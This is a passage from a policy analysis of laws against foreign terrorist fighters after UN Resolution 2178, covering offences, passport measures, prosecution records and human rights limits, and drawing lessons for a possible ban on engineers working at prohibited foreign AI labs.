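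Delisting the group took longer. The UN sanctions committee removed Al-Nusra, listed since May 2014, on 27 February 2026 (Massoud 2026, *UN Security Council removes Al Nusra Front and Hayat Tahrir from sanctions*). The committee acted by consensus at the request of Syria's new government (Arab News, *In major policy shift on Syria, UN Security Council lifts sanctions*). The decision covered all the group's aliases, including HTS (Abdulghany 2026, *Delisting “Hay’at Tahrir al-Sham” and “al-Nusra” from UN Sanctions*). The United States lifted its last terrorist designation of HTS in August.

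The committee removed three more names, this time of individuals, in October 2026, according to the UN press release in Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026). One was Shafi al-Ajmi, a Kuwaiti who had raised money for Al-Nusra. The committee had listed him on 23 September 2014, the day before the Council adopted Resolution 2178. Another was Iyad al-Toubasi, a Jordanian who had commanded Al-Nusra's forces on the Syrian coast and so fitted the resolution's definition of a foreign terrorist fighter. He was reportedly killed in 2018, eight years before his name was removed.

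It mattered more to surviving foreigners who had joined the winning side. The new government gave several of them senior army ranks within weeks of taking power. In mid-2025, with American consent, it began integrating about 3,500 foreign fighters into an army division. Most were Uighurs from China and neighbouring countries, many of them linked to a Uighur militant group that the UN had listed since 2002. Foreigners who had joined ISIL received no such benefits. ISIL stayed on the UN list, and thousands of its foreign members and their families had ended up in prisons and camps in northeastern Syria.

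Delisting ended the asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo, but it did not pardon people who had already joined. A court trying a man who joined Al-Nusra in 2014 would normally apply the law as it stood then. However, somebody who travels to Syria now to serve under the same commanders is joining the army of a recognised government, and a prosecutor can no longer use the list to show that the purpose was terrorist.

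A list of prohibited AI labs could change just as quickly, for instance if the host country joined the agreement. Engineers who had moved there earlier to work for a listed lab would have committed a crime, even though the same job would now be legal. Drafters would have to decide in advance whether those offences lapse.

### Three ways to write the law

At least 47 countries passed laws or regulations against foreign fighters between 2013 and late 2016, most of them to comply with Resolution 2178, according to Human Rights Watch's *Foreign terrorist fighter laws* (2016). Most of these laws rely on one or more of three kinds of offence:

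| Offence | Examples | What the prosecutor must prove | What the prosecutor can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel for a terrorist purpose | Riga Protocol, EU directive | The journey or attempt, and the traveller's purpose | Arrival, or any act of violence |
| Membership or support | United States, United Kingdom, Germany | That the group is a banned or terrorist one, and that the accused joined or helped it | A plan for any particular attack |
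| Entering a declared area | Australia, United Kingdom | That the accused was in the area and is a national or resident | Any terrorist purpose |

The travel offence follows the resolution most closely. In a second Just Security post, Scheinin had objected that Resolution 2178 was not based on a treaty. In 2001 the Security Council had borrowed from a convention that states could later ratify, which made up for imposing duties by resolution, but in 2014 there was no such convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, partly met this objection in October 2015 with the Riga Protocol, an addition to its convention on preventing terrorism. Parties must make it a crime to travel abroad for the purpose of terrorism, and to fund or organise such travel. The protocol avoids having to define terrorism by relying on the offences in a list of existing treaties.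 However, it keeps the resolution's wording about nationality and residence, so the gap for dual nationals remains.

The EU closed that gap in Directive 2017/541. Each member state must punish travel to any other country for a terrorist purpose, even if the traveller is also a national of that country. The directive defines a terrorist offence as one of a list of violent or destructive acts, committed with an aim such as seriously intimidating a population. It also covers people who travel to take part in a terrorist group's activities, knowing that this will contribute to the group's crimes. A court can therefore convict someone who went to drive lorries for ISIL without proof that he planned to attack anyone.

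The main difficulty is still proving the traveller's purpose. Ambos asked how a border guard could tell a tourist bound for Turkey from a man who will go on to join ISIL, and feared that guards would look for long beards, robes and a Koran in the luggage. At trial, prosecutors usually have to rely on other evidence, such as messages to a recruiter or a farewell letter. An engineer's purpose would usually be easier to prove, because people who move abroad for a job tend to have a contract and a work visa, although those who knew the job was illegal would presumably be more careful.

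In 2013 Belgium's senior ministers rejected a proposal to criminalise travel to Syria to join the fighting, according to the Global Center's brief. They expected trouble with evidence and little deterrent effect, and they worried that families would stop reporting relatives who might go to prison. A ban was also hard to reconcile with Belgium's opposition to Assad. Belgium made terrorist travel a crime in 2015. The Security Council's resolution and the Paris attacks that January were both reasons for the change, so it is hard to say how much the resolution achieved by itself.

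Germany also changed its position. Ambos had thought that a law against crossing a border with a terrorist purpose would almost certainly fail constitutional review. Parliament enacted a version in 2015, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld it two years later.

Some countries could prosecute people who went to fight abroad under general offences. A Dutch court convicted two men who meant to join the fighting in Syria of preparing to commit murder, rather than of travelling. Britain has a broad offence of preparing terrorist acts, which can cover both the journey and the preparations for it.

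Membership offences depend mostly on the status of the organisation rather than on the accused's purpose. In Britain it is a crime to belong to a group that the government has banned. American prosecutors mainly use a law against giving "material support" to a designated foreign terrorist organisation, and a person's own labour can count as support. They must show that the accused knew about the designation or about the group's terrorism, but not that the accused wanted to further that terrorism. In Germany the criminal courts decide whether a group is a terrorist association, so the law does not depend on a list in the same way.

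With a list, prosecutors do not have to prove in every trial what ISIL is. Courts must still decide what counts as joining, which is hard when the accused cooked for fighters or married one. Of the three kinds of offence, this one looks easiest to adapt to AI, because a lab keeps a payroll and employment there is much easier to prove than membership of ISIL. It would also apply to people who worked for the lab remotely without travelling.

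Australia went further in 2014 and made it a crime to enter or remain in an area that the foreign minister has declared, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The minister may declare an area if a listed terrorist organisation is engaging in hostile activity there, and did so for Syria's Raqqa province in 2014 and Iraq's Mosul district in 2015. The prosecution must show that the accused went there and was at least reckless about whether the area had been declared. It need not show why the accused went, but the accused can point to evidence of an approved reason, such as aid work, journalism or a genuine family visit. The accused must have had no other reason to be there, so a man who visits his mother and also does some business could lose the exemption.

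Britain copied the idea in 2019, with the same maximum sentence. The law allows a defence of reasonable excuse and gives people already in a designated area a month to leave. The government designated no areas in the first years after the law passed. Since 2016, Denmark has required people to get a permit before entering certain conflict zones.

This kind of law is the easiest for prosecutors to use, but it also burdens innocent travellers the most. If it is tolerable, that is because few people had a good reason to visit Raqqa under ISIL. A frontier lab is likely to be in a large city with many other employers, so no government could sensibly ban its citizens from the whole city. The Danish permit is the more useful model, since a state could use permits to let its engineers take some foreign jobs but not others.

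### Passports, citizenship and passenger data

Governments also used measures that need no criminal conviction. *Foreign Terrorist Fighters* (Duffy, 2019) notes that these include travel bans, the removal of travel documents, house arrest, asset freezes, deportation and the loss of citizenship. Resolution 2178 requires few of these by name. Paragraph 2 reaffirms that states must control their borders and the issuing of passports, but governments chose most of the specific measures themselves.

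Seizing a passport is the simplest way to stop a journey, and the legal threshold is much lower than for a conviction. Dutch authorities can revoke a passport if they have good reason to suspect that the holder will threaten the security of the Netherlands or a friendly state once abroad. France's 2014 law lets the state withdraw a suspect's documents for up to two years. In 2015, British police gained the power to hold a traveller's documents for up to 30 days, with a judge's approval after the first 14 days. Taking passports was not enough in Germany, because its citizens can reach Turkey with an identity card, so it changed the law to let officials replace the card with one that is not valid for leaving the country.

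These powers would work as well on engineers as they do on fighters. Whether a government may lawfully keep somebody in the country to stop them from taking a job abroad is a separate question, which human rights law covers in some detail.

Governments take away citizenship mainly to stop people from coming back. By 2016 around 4,000 people from the EU had gone to Syria and Iraq, and about 30 percent of them had returned, according to estimates in Scherrer, Isaksson and colleagues (2018), *The return of foreign fighters to EU soil*. Governments feared that returnees would carry out attacks, and a few returnees did. But Duffy cites historical analyses suggesting that no more than 11 percent of returning foreign fighters pose a terrorist threat.

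International law forbids governments to make people stateless in most circumstances, so laws that revoke citizenship fall mainly on dual nationals. Austria passed one in 2014 for dual nationals who take part in armed conflicts abroad. The Netherlands could already revoke citizenship after a terrorism conviction, and since 2017 it has also been able to revoke it without a conviction if the person joined a listed organisation. In 2019 its highest administrative court overturned two such decisions because the government had not shown that the men were still with the group after the list came out. That ruling is relevant to any plan to punish work for a named AI lab, since many of the staff would have joined before the lab was named.

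Revoking citizenship makes little sense as a way to carry out Resolution 2178, because it does not stop the journey and leaves another country to deal with the fighter. It would make even less sense for AI staff. A state can punish its nationals for what they do abroad because they are its nationals. An engineer who lost that citizenship but held another could keep working abroad, and the first state would no longer have that basis for punishing the work.

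Passenger data help a state to spot travellers before they leave. In 2014 the Council had asked states to collect passenger lists only to detect people on the UN sanctions list, a check that would miss nearly every first-time recruit. Resolution 2396, of December 2017, made the collection compulsory. States must now be able to collect and analyse both the passport details that airlines send ahead and booking records, which can show how a passenger paid and who is travelling with them. They must also keep watch lists of known and suspected terrorists and collect biometric data such as fingerprints.

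Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, objected to how these powers came about in Just Security's *The UN Security Council, Global Watch Lists, Biometrics*. National parliaments would normally debate such powers at length, she wrote, but the Council presented parliaments with a finished decision.

The systems for checking booking records now exist, and they could technically be used to look for people other than terrorists. A booking record shows where somebody is going but not why, so it is useful mainly when a government already has a name to look for. That could work for AI, because few people have the relevant skills and their employers know who they are. The law is a bigger obstacle. Since 2016 the EU has allowed its members to use booking records only against terrorism and a list of serious crimes, and it would have to add working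 for a prohibited lab to that list before members could use the records to look for engineers.

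## The prosecution record and what explains it

Most of the people who went to join ISIL have never stood trial in their own country. More than 40,000 foreigners from 110 states travelled to the war in Syria and Iraq, according to a fact sheet from the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), the UN body that assesses how states carry out the Security Council's counter-terrorism resolutions. Many countries passed laws and convicted at least one person. But British courts had convicted fewer than one in twenty of those who left, according to figures for travellers and convictions given to Parliament.

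### Counting countries

The early tallies were of countries rather than people. In a progress update, the Global Coalition, the US-led alliance against ISIL, reported that 40 countries had passed or updated laws to deal with foreign terrorist fighters, 38 had reported arrests, 30 had brought charges and 20 had successfully prosecuted suspects.

The update is undated but probably comes from 2016. The Coalition counted 55 partners that had agreed to share information with the United States and 58 countries that were giving Interpol profiles of fighters. Siberell (2016) gave the same two figures in testimony to a US Senate committee on 26 May 2016. Siberell also counted at least 35 countries with arrests and 12 with successful prosecutions, a little lower than the Coalition's numbers, so the update may have come out some months after the testimony. But Siberell counted more countries with new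 laws, about 45, so the two lists cannot have used quite the same test.

In the tally of 20 countries out of 40, a country with one conviction counts as much as a country with a hundred, so the tally doesn't measure how much prosecution took place.

The next tallies were larger and less informative. The Global Coalition's *Foreign Terrorist Fighter Flows Decline Over Past Year* counted more than 60 countries with new laws and at least 65 that had arrested or prosecuted someone. The figures rose to 69 and 70 in its *Preventing the flow of foreign fighters*. Both tallies combine arrests with prosecutions and include people who only helped fighters to travel, so neither shows whether convictions kept pace. In both, slightly more countries had acted against suspects than had new laws, presumably because some police forces used existing laws.

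### How many people courts convicted

Calculating a conviction rate requires a count of the people who could have been convicted, and estimates of that number vary widely. *Assessing Policies on Returning Foreign Terrorist Fighters* (2018) reports that some 5,000 men, women and children had left Europe and about 1,500 had come back. HCSS, a Dutch think tank, put the number of European fighters at 6,800 or more and the returnees at nearly 2,000. Omtzigt (2022), in *Addressing the issue of Daesh foreign fighters and their families returning*, a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, cites an estimate that over half had returned. The estimated share who returned therefore ranges from about 30 percent to over half, which is a wide range even though the studies cover different dates and perhaps different parts of Europe, and some include families.

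British courts appear to have convicted a small share of the people who went to join ISIL. *Important House of Lords debate on the report of the Joint Committee* (Alton, 2025) reproduces a debate in which one peer said that some 900 British citizens had gone to Syria and Iraq to join ISIL and that some 425 were now back. The government had told Parliament that "over 32" people who had gone there as ISIL fighters had been convicted of terrorism offences in British courts. If the true number is close to 32, courts convicted about 7.5 percent of those who returned and 3.6 percent of everyone who left.

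Neither rate is exact. According to Westminster Brief, a Commons speaker in May 2025 also used the figure of 32, but for people Britain had prosecuted rather than convicted. Either nearly every prosecution succeeded or politicians use the two words loosely. The 425 may also include people who joined other groups or did nothing that a court could punish.

Of the 868 travellers without a conviction, about 475, or 55 percent, had not come back. The other 393 or so were in Britain, where the police could have arrested them. To get more convictions, the British government would therefore have had to solve two separate problems of similar size: getting hold of the people abroad and proving cases against the people at home.

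The balance was different in other countries because the share of fighters who returned varied so much. The table uses HCSS's estimates of that share. The last column is a hypothetical calculation that assumes every country's courts convicted half of all returnees.

| Country | Share of fighters who returned | Convictions per 100 travellers, if courts convicted half of all returnees |
|---|---|---|
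| Finland | 53.8% | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 50.0% | 25 |
| Denmark | 49.6% | 25 |
| Spain | 14.7% | 7 |
| France | 14.2% | 7 |
| Italy | 10.5% | 5 |

Italy would look five times worse than Finland on the rate per traveller, although its prosecutors had done equally well. The rate per returnee is therefore a fairer way to judge prosecutors, but the rate per traveller is better for judging a policy because it includes the people the law never reached.

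Counting children also distorts the prosecution rate. By October 2020 the United States had brought 27 of its citizens home from Syria and Iraq and charged ten of them, or 37 percent. Most of the other 17 were children, so prosecutors had charged nearly all the adults. The American numbers are far smaller than the British ones, and the US government had chosen to bring these people home, often intending to prosecute them.

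Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) reports that courts in 21 EU member states convicted 406 people of terrorist offences in 2025 and acquitted 99. There were 426 convictions in 2024 and 290 in 2023. These totals cover every kind of terrorism and include people who never left home, so they are not a count of foreign fighters. Courts convicted 88 percent of defendants in jihadist cases, which suggests that most weak cases end before trial.

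The travel offence now plays a small part in EU terrorism arrests. It was the main suspicion in only 15 of the 486 arrests that member states reported for 2025, and an additional one in nine more. Police made 73 arrests for membership of jihadist groups and another 40 for taking part in their activities. Few people were still trying to reach Syria by then, so the figures do not prove that the travel offence was useless in 2015. But they are consistent with the idea that a law against belonging to a named organisation stays useful longer than a law against the journey, which matters for any rule built around named AI labs.

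### Laws that came too late

Criminal law generally cannot punish people for something that was legal when they did it. Fighters returned to Europe mostly in two waves, in 2013–2014 and early 2015, according to *Overview and key findings* (2018). Many had therefore left, fought and come home before their governments passed the laws that Resolution 2178 required. The same study found that states did not systematically prosecute or convict these early returnees.

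The lack of a specific offence is only part of the reason, since Britain and Germany already had broad terrorism laws. Until late 2015, most governments let fighters leave, hoping they would not come back. In November 2015, ISIL attacked Paris, and seven of the nine attackers were returned fighters. After that, governments treated departures as a danger to their own countries as well as to Syria.

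The gap in the law lasted longer outside the richer countries. CTED's third report on the resolution, which Equipo Nizkor republished, called the lack of criminal laws "a major shortfall" in all seven regions it covered, from West Africa to South-East Asia. Even in Europe, Omtzigt noted, only 23 states had ratified the Riga Protocol by mid-2022. Sweden did not make it a crime to take part in a terrorist organisation until 2023.

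A ban on working for a foreign AI lab could still apply to engineers who moved before it took effect, if the offence covered continuing to work there as well as going there.

### Evidence from a war zone

When a crime happens abroad, prosecutors normally ask the government there for documents and witnesses under a mutual legal assistance agreement. They had no government to ask in northeast Syria, where the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a US-backed, Kurdish-led militia, ran the territory and held the prisoners. Many countries avoided dealing with the SDF for fear of seeming to recognise it as a state.

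The Global Observatory's *The Prosecution Challenges of Travelers to the Islamic State* says judges and prosecutors were left with border records, plane tickets to Turkey, and statements from local people and fellow travellers. Such evidence can prove that a man went to Syria and perhaps why, but rarely what he did there. Prosecutors therefore turned to lesser charges, such as preparing terrorist acts. The travel offence was made for such cases and allows a conviction, though not for the worst thing the person did.

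The UN tried to help prosecutors get the evidence they lacked. In 2016 the General Assembly set up a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, and the Security Council later created a team, UNITAD, to investigate ISIL's crimes in Iraq. UNITAD provided evidence for dozens of trials in several countries. But UN evidence does not guarantee a conviction. In 2020 a Finnish appeal court dismissed all charges against two Iraqi men accused of taking part in the Camp Speicher massacre, in which ISIL killed more than a thousand Iraqis. UNITAD had helped with the case, but the witnesses were anonymous, which made it hard for the defence to challenge them.

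Prosecutions go better when victims can testify in open court. In March 2025 a French court convicted five people over the kidnapping and torture of four French journalists and other Western hostages in Syria in 2013 and 2014. The sentences ranged from 20 years to life, according to Europol. The journalists had survived and could testify, a chance few of ISIL's Syrian and Iraqi victims have had in a European court.

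### What the state knows but cannot use

A government may be fairly sure what a returnee did and still be unable to prove it in court. Intelligence services don't want to reveal an informant or a surveillance method, and British law generally keeps intercepted phone calls out of criminal trials.

Soldiers fighting a war may find membership forms and telephones in an ISIL office, but they are not preparing a court case. If nobody recorded who found a phone and who handled it afterwards, a defence lawyer can argue that somebody tampered with it. CTED has published non-binding guidelines on making such "battlefield evidence" fit for a criminal court. The United States has pressed other countries to admit it and has given European governments travel records and other material. In 2022, Omtzigt was still asking European states to ensure their courts could accept it.

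This obstacle is less specific to war than the previous one. A state that learned from a spy or an intercepted message that its citizen was training models at a forbidden lab would also have to choose between prosecuting the citizen and keeping its source secret.

### Fighters who died, and trials without them

Al Arabiya's *Most EU foreign fighters in Iraq, Syria are from 4 nations* (2016) reported a count by a research centre in The Hague, which found that about 14 percent of the fighters from the EU had died on the battlefield by then. The final share must be higher, because the battles for Mosul and Raqqa came later. If 14 percent of Britain's travellers died, its 32 convictions would amount to 4.1 percent of the survivors, compared with 3.6 percent of all travellers. Deaths on that scale explain part of the low conviction rate, but not the largest part.

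Conviction totals are a poor guide to how many fighters are in prison, because some courts convict people who are missing or dead. In 2015 Belgium accounted for about 60 percent of all people tried in the 12 EU states with data, but only 5 percent of the terrorists its courts had convicted since 2014 were in jail in July 2016, according to The Brussels Times' *Three years after the Brussels attacks*. Trials in absentia probably explain much of the difference. In February 2015, for example, an Antwerp court convicted 45 members of Sharia4Belgium, a group that had sent recruits to Syria. Most did not appear, and some were probably already dead.

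The Netherlands also tries fighters in absentia. The Global Observatory notes that this may not work in Germany, where judges must hear the evidence directly.

### Prisoners whom nobody wanted back

Prisoners were by far the largest group beyond the reach of their home courts. After ISIL lost its last territory in 2019, the SDF held more than 10,000 men and teenage boys, according to The Washington Institute's *Iraq’s Islamic State Trials*. About 5,000 were Syrian, 3,000 Iraqi and 2,000 from other countries. The SDF had no legal authority to deport or try them. Its local courts reportedly tried Syrians but not foreigners. The foreigners therefore stayed in prison for years without charge unless their governments repatriated them.

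Many governments refused to bring the prisoners home, citing security and politics, and some revoked their citizenship. Germany accepted that its citizens had a right to return but pointed to its lack of consular access in the area. Governments also feared that, because of the problems with evidence, they might fail to convict a suspected fighter and have to release him, when he would have remained in prison if left abroad.

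Kosovo, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Russia chose instead a policy of bringing their nationals home and prosecuting them. In April 2019 Kosovo flew home 110 people in one operation, most of them children.

Resolution 2178 required states to be able to prosecute their nationals, but it did not require them to repatriate anyone. A government could pass an exemplary law against foreign terrorist fighters, leave its citizens in a Syrian prison and still claim to have complied.

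### The veto of August 2020

The Council tried to address the problem in 2020, when Indonesia proposed a resolution on the prosecution, rehabilitation and reintegration of foreign terrorist fighters. Negotiations were difficult. Russia and the United States were disappointed that the draft did not directly mention repatriation, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2020). The draft supported the return of children but not of fighters or their families, according to The Times of Israel's *US vetoes UN resolution on prosecuting, rehabilitating Islamic State fighters*.

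On 31 August the United States vetoed the draft resolution, although all fourteen other members, including Russia, had voted for it, according to Security Council Report's *S/2020/865* (2020). AP's *US vetoes UN resolution over Islamic State fighters' return* quotes the American ambassador, Kelly Craft, calling repatriation "the crucial first step" and the draft "worse than no resolution at all".

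Just Security's *Despite US Veto, Desperate ISIS Suspects and Families Remain at Risk* reports that UN sources suggested another motive. They said Washington may have been retaliating because the Council had two weeks earlier rejected its proposal to extend an arms embargo on Iran. Both explanations could be true, and the stated one matches what the United States had been asking other governments to do for some time.

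The veto probably changed little for the prisoners, since the draft would not have obliged any country to take them. It is more interesting as a sign of the limits of the 2014 agreement. Every Council member could support a duty to stop people from leaving, but governments would have lost votes at home over a duty to take them back, and the Council could not find a text on returns that all five permanent members would accept.

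### The detainees in 2026

Early in 2026 the detention system in northeast Syria collapsed, and US forces moved 5,704 suspected ISIL members to Iraq. They have 67 nationalities, according to Rudaw's *Iraq completes interrogations for 5704 alleged terrorists from 67 nationalities*. Of these detainees, 3,497 are Syrian and 474 are Iraqi, leaving 1,733 from other countries, including 19 EU countries.

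Iraq announced on 1 September that it had finished interrogating all of them since starting in February, a rate of well over 20 people a day. Investigators cleared nine detainees for lack of evidence, among them a Finn and an American, and found insufficient legal grounds to try another 457, all Syrians. They linked only six suspects directly to the enslavement of Yazidis, a religious minority against whom ISIL committed genocide.

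The first trials from this group began in November, when six Syrians appeared before a Baghdad court, according to *Trials in Iraq under way for thousands of ISIS suspects* (Mahmoud, 2026). NPR had already attended trials in October of French suspects who had come from Syria, according to *In Iraq, ISIS members once jailed in Syria face trial* (Arraf, 2026), but those suspects may have arrived in an earlier transfer.

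Iraqi courts will convict far more easily than European ones. They use a 2005 anti-terrorism law under which membership of a terrorist organisation can carry the death penalty, so prosecutors do not have to prove that a defendant killed anyone. Human Rights Watch's *Iraq* (2026) warns of unfair trials followed by executions, and the group had earlier said that some Iraqi convictions rested on confessions allegedly obtained through torture. Many convictions in Baghdad would therefore be poor evidence that the legal system built after 2014 had worked.

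Iraq wants other countries to take back their detained nationals. In August an Iraqi government source said that several were delaying, according to Shafaq News' *Countries stall repatriation of ISIS detainees held in Iraq* (2026). Twelve years after the Council asked home states to be ready to prosecute, the largest set of trials is taking place in Iraq, and most of the defendants are foreigners.

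Even this unsatisfactory substitute would be unavailable for AI staff, because the host country would have no reason to prosecute a lab's engineers or to detain them until someone else did.

### Short sentences

When courts did convict, many sentences were modest. Europol reports that two-thirds of prison terms for terrorist offences across the EU in 2025 were five years or less, and the average was six years. A few very serious cases pull up that average, because life sentences count as 40 years unless the court set a different number.

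One German case shows a preparatory offence in practice. A man sent about $1,700 in cryptocurrency to ISIL, trained with firearms and planned to join the group's Afghan branch, using a pilgrimage to Mecca with his mother as cover. Police arrested him at the airport in 2024, and in March 2025 a court sentenced him to three years. That seems reasonable for someone arrested before he left. It would seem much too light for someone who had spent four years with ISIL, but such a person may get a similar sentence if prosecutors can prove only the journey and the training.

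Some prosecutors now add charges of war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide to the terrorism charge. The practice has spread to more EU countries, according to Eurojust's *New report on cumulative prosecutions highlights legal pathways to comprehensive accountability* (2025). In 2021 a German court convicted an Iraqi ISIL member of genocide for letting a five-year-old Yazidi girl die chained in the sun. It was the first genocide conviction anywhere for a crime against a Yazidi. Eurojust announced that work by a joint team from Sweden, France, the Netherlands and Belgium had led to two convictions by April 2025.

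By May 2025, Britain had not prosecuted any returnee for an international crime. These charges also require evidence of what the defendant did to particular victims, which was the original difficulty. They can lengthen sentences in the best-documented cases but will make little difference in the average one.

### Weak capacity

Many states lacked the necessary staff and systems. A 2015 CTED report to the UN Security Council found that few states in the five regions it covered received passenger information before a flight arrived, and even fewer had a proper system for using it. Only a handful of countries have much experience with evidence from conflict zones.

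In 2021, a global survey found that many affected states still had no comprehensive strategy for prosecuting and reintegrating fighters. According to a later CTED fact sheet on the survey, some of them improvised, with too little money and too few people. Even after a conviction, prisons must keep fighters apart from possible recruits, and someone must monitor them after release.

Weak enforcement capacity probably explains little of the British or French record, but it matters for a rule meant to bind every state. An engineer who wanted to avoid a ban could become a national of whichever country was least able to enforce it, or leave from there.

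### Did the law reduce travel?

The flow of fighters fell. Estimates put it at about 2,000 a month in 2014, 500 a month in 2016 and fewer than a dozen a month by 2020. Governments passed most of their laws in the same years, but at least three other things also changed, so the timing alone doesn't show that the laws caused the fall.

Turkey, the main way into Syria, became much harder to cross. It deported more than 3,500 suspected fighters in 18 months and refused entry to 2,200 more, according to the Global Coalition. By October 2017 its list of banned travellers had grown to 53,781 names from 145 countries. *The Flow of Foreign Fighters to the Islamic State* (Center for American Progress, 2016) had recommended stronger laws and measures against the Turkish route separately. They should be considered separately, because a man whom Turkey turns back at Istanbul airport has not been deterred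 by the threat of prison at home.

At least 31 other countries also improved their screening of travellers, and Interpol's database of suspected fighters grew to 43,000 names, according to the Global Coalition. Resolution 2178 also led to some of these measures, so it may have reduced travel considerably even if its travel offence did not.

Meanwhile ISIL was losing the war. By June 2016 it had lost 47 percent of its territory in Iraq and 20 percent in Syria, according to testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Hearing 114-754*. That year Turkish-led forces, with the coalition's support, drove it from the last stretch of the Turkish border it held. The self-declared caliphate had been the main attraction for foreign fighters, and it was shrinking each month. ISIL had also begun telling its sympathisers to attack at home instead of travelling to join it.

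Comparing countries might help separate these causes. If the new offences deterred people, departures should have fallen first in the countries that passed them first, even though travellers from every country faced the same Turkish border and shrinking caliphate. That comparison would require reliable monthly departure figures for each country, and governments often learned of a departure only after the person had reached Syria. It would also have to account for the countries with the most departures having the most reason to legislate early. The totals alone are not enough to determine how many people considered going but stayed home for fear of prison.

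In Africa, a decade of laws against terrorist travel had not stopped people from crossing a nearby border to join a group that still held territory. In 2025, roughly 11,500 foreigners were fighting for ISIL's branches in five conflict zones, most of them in West Africa and the Sahel. The Somali branch grew from about 300 fighters in 2023 to 1,600 in early 2025. About half were foreigners, with Ethiopians reportedly the largest group. This is only a partial test of the laws, because some of the fighters' home countries may enforce them poorly, and it does not show that a well-enforced law would fail.

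The offences clearly helped the police stop particular people, such as the German on his way to Mecca. In the United States, a 22-year-old tried twice in December 2024 to fly from Minneapolis to join ISIL in Somalia. Both attempts failed, and prosecutors charged him with material support. They also allege that he then began planning an attack at home, which is the risk of blocking a journey without arresting the traveller. These laws gave the police grounds to act before anybody got hurt, which is useful whether or not the threat of prison deters others.

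Apart from the threat of punishment at home, most of the pressures that reduced travel to Syria would not apply to engineers considering a foreign AI lab, which might be growing and raising salaries each year. A ban would therefore depend largely on that threat, and the record on foreign fighters does not show that the threat can keep people from leaving largely by itself.

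## Human rights limits on stopping people from leaving or working abroad

If the threat of prison does not keep engineers from joining a foreign AI lab, a government may want to stop them from leaving the country. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on civil liberties, protects everyone's right to leave any country, including their own. Governments relied on exceptions to this right when they took passports from people bound for Syria, but those exceptions are harder to use against somebody who only wants to take a job.

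### The test in Article 12

Under Article 12(3), a state may restrict the right to leave only if its law provides for the restriction. The restriction must also be necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others, and consistent with the other rights in the covenant. The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts that monitors the covenant, explains how to apply these conditions in *General Comment No. 27* (1999). The committee's comments do not bind states, but European judges have relied on this one.

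According to the committee, people may leave for any reason and for any length of time. They may also choose their destination, if that country agrees to admit them, so even a rule that barred engineers from going to just one country would need a justification. Refusing someone a passport can also restrict the right to leave, because few people can travel far without one.

The law must use precise criteria and may not give officials "unfettered discretion". A statute that let a minister stop anyone whose departure might make AI more dangerous would probably not meet this requirement. One that named the labs and described the banned work would be much more likely to meet it.

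Necessity is harder to show. The measure must be capable of achieving its purpose, the least intrusive of those that might achieve it, and proportionate to the interest it protects. The law itself must pass this test, and officials and courts must also apply it to each person and give reasons. The UN Human Rights Committee says a state would fail the test if it stopped people from leaving merely because they hold "State secrets". The committee had already objected to exit visas for such people in its *Concluding Observations* on one country. It accepts, however, that a state may keep people out of military zones.

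Restrictions must be consistent with other rights, so they cannot discriminate. A government could not limit its ban to engineers whose families came from the country hosting the lab, even if its security service thought they were the most likely to go.

A government might try to avoid the test by suspending the right. Article 4 of the covenant allows this during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, the danger is large enough. But the power to suspend rights is meant for temporary crises, and a ban on working for foreign labs might have to last for decades.

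### The right to work and the freedom to do research

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects people's opportunity to earn a living by work they freely choose or accept. It also commits states to respect the freedom necessary for scientific research. States may limit these rights only by law, in ways compatible with the nature of the rights, and solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society.

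An engineer could invoke both rights against a ban on working for a foreign lab. But neither right guarantees a particular job, and states often forbid dangerous work, such as making nerve gas. A government that had banned a type of AI research at home could plausibly argue that its citizens have no more right to do it abroad.

That argument is much weaker for a government that still allows the work at home. Suppose a country outside the AI agreement has a small lab, and the Security Council orders the country to stop its engineers from working at a bigger lab in a neighboring country. The engineers could do the same research at home but not abroad, where they might earn twice as much. A judge would reasonably wonder whether the ban protected the public or the domestic lab.

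The United States and China, the two countries that MIRI's plan needs first, have each ratified only one of these treaties. The United States is a party to the covenant on civil and political rights, and China to the one on economic, social and cultural rights. Neither country lets individuals take complaints to the committees that monitor the treaties, so in practice an American or Chinese engineer would have to rely on national law.

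### Rocket workers who knew state secrets

The closest rulings come from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. A protocol to that convention protects the right to leave in almost the same words as Article 12. Not every European country has accepted the protocol. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, signed it but never ratified it.

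The first ruling was the European Court of Human Rights' *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Arkadiy Bartik had worked since 1977 for Raduga, a state corporation that developed rocket and space devices, and had signed several promises to keep its secrets. He resigned in August 1996. A few months later his father fell ill in Germany, and Bartik applied for a passport to visit him. The authorities refused because he had known top-secret information. The ban ran for five years from his last access to that information, until August 2001. He had also been unable to travel abroad while he worked at Raduga, so he could not leave Russia for 24 years in total.

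The judges accepted that Russian law allowed the ban and that national security was a legitimate aim. Russia lost because it could not explain how the ban served that aim. When the Soviet state designed such bans, it also censored letters and controlled its citizens' contacts with foreigners, so keeping people who knew secrets in the country helped protect those secrets. By the 1990s, the applicant could write to a foreigner or meet one in Moscow. The Russian courts had asked only whether his information was still secret, not whether it was necessary to keep him in the country or whether a milder measure would do.

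In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the next case at the European Court of Human Rights, Russia argued that the facts were different from Bartik's. Sergey Soltysyak had been an army officer at the Baikonur space launch site, with access to secret information about rocket tests. He retired in 2004 and applied for a passport, but the authorities barred him from leaving the country until August 2009. Unlike Bartik, he had signed a contract accepting a travel ban of up to five years and had received a 20 percent pay rise for it. The government also argued that foreign spies or terrorists might get hold of him abroad.

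The court rejected these arguments. It found that the last months of the ban had no legal basis, because the five years had run out in December 2008. The rest was disproportionate because, as in Bartik's case, Soltysyak could pass on what he knew without going abroad or even meeting anyone. The judges called the kidnapping argument "mere conjecture", noting that Russia applied the ban to everyone who had known secrets, without assessing the risk to Soltysyak in particular.

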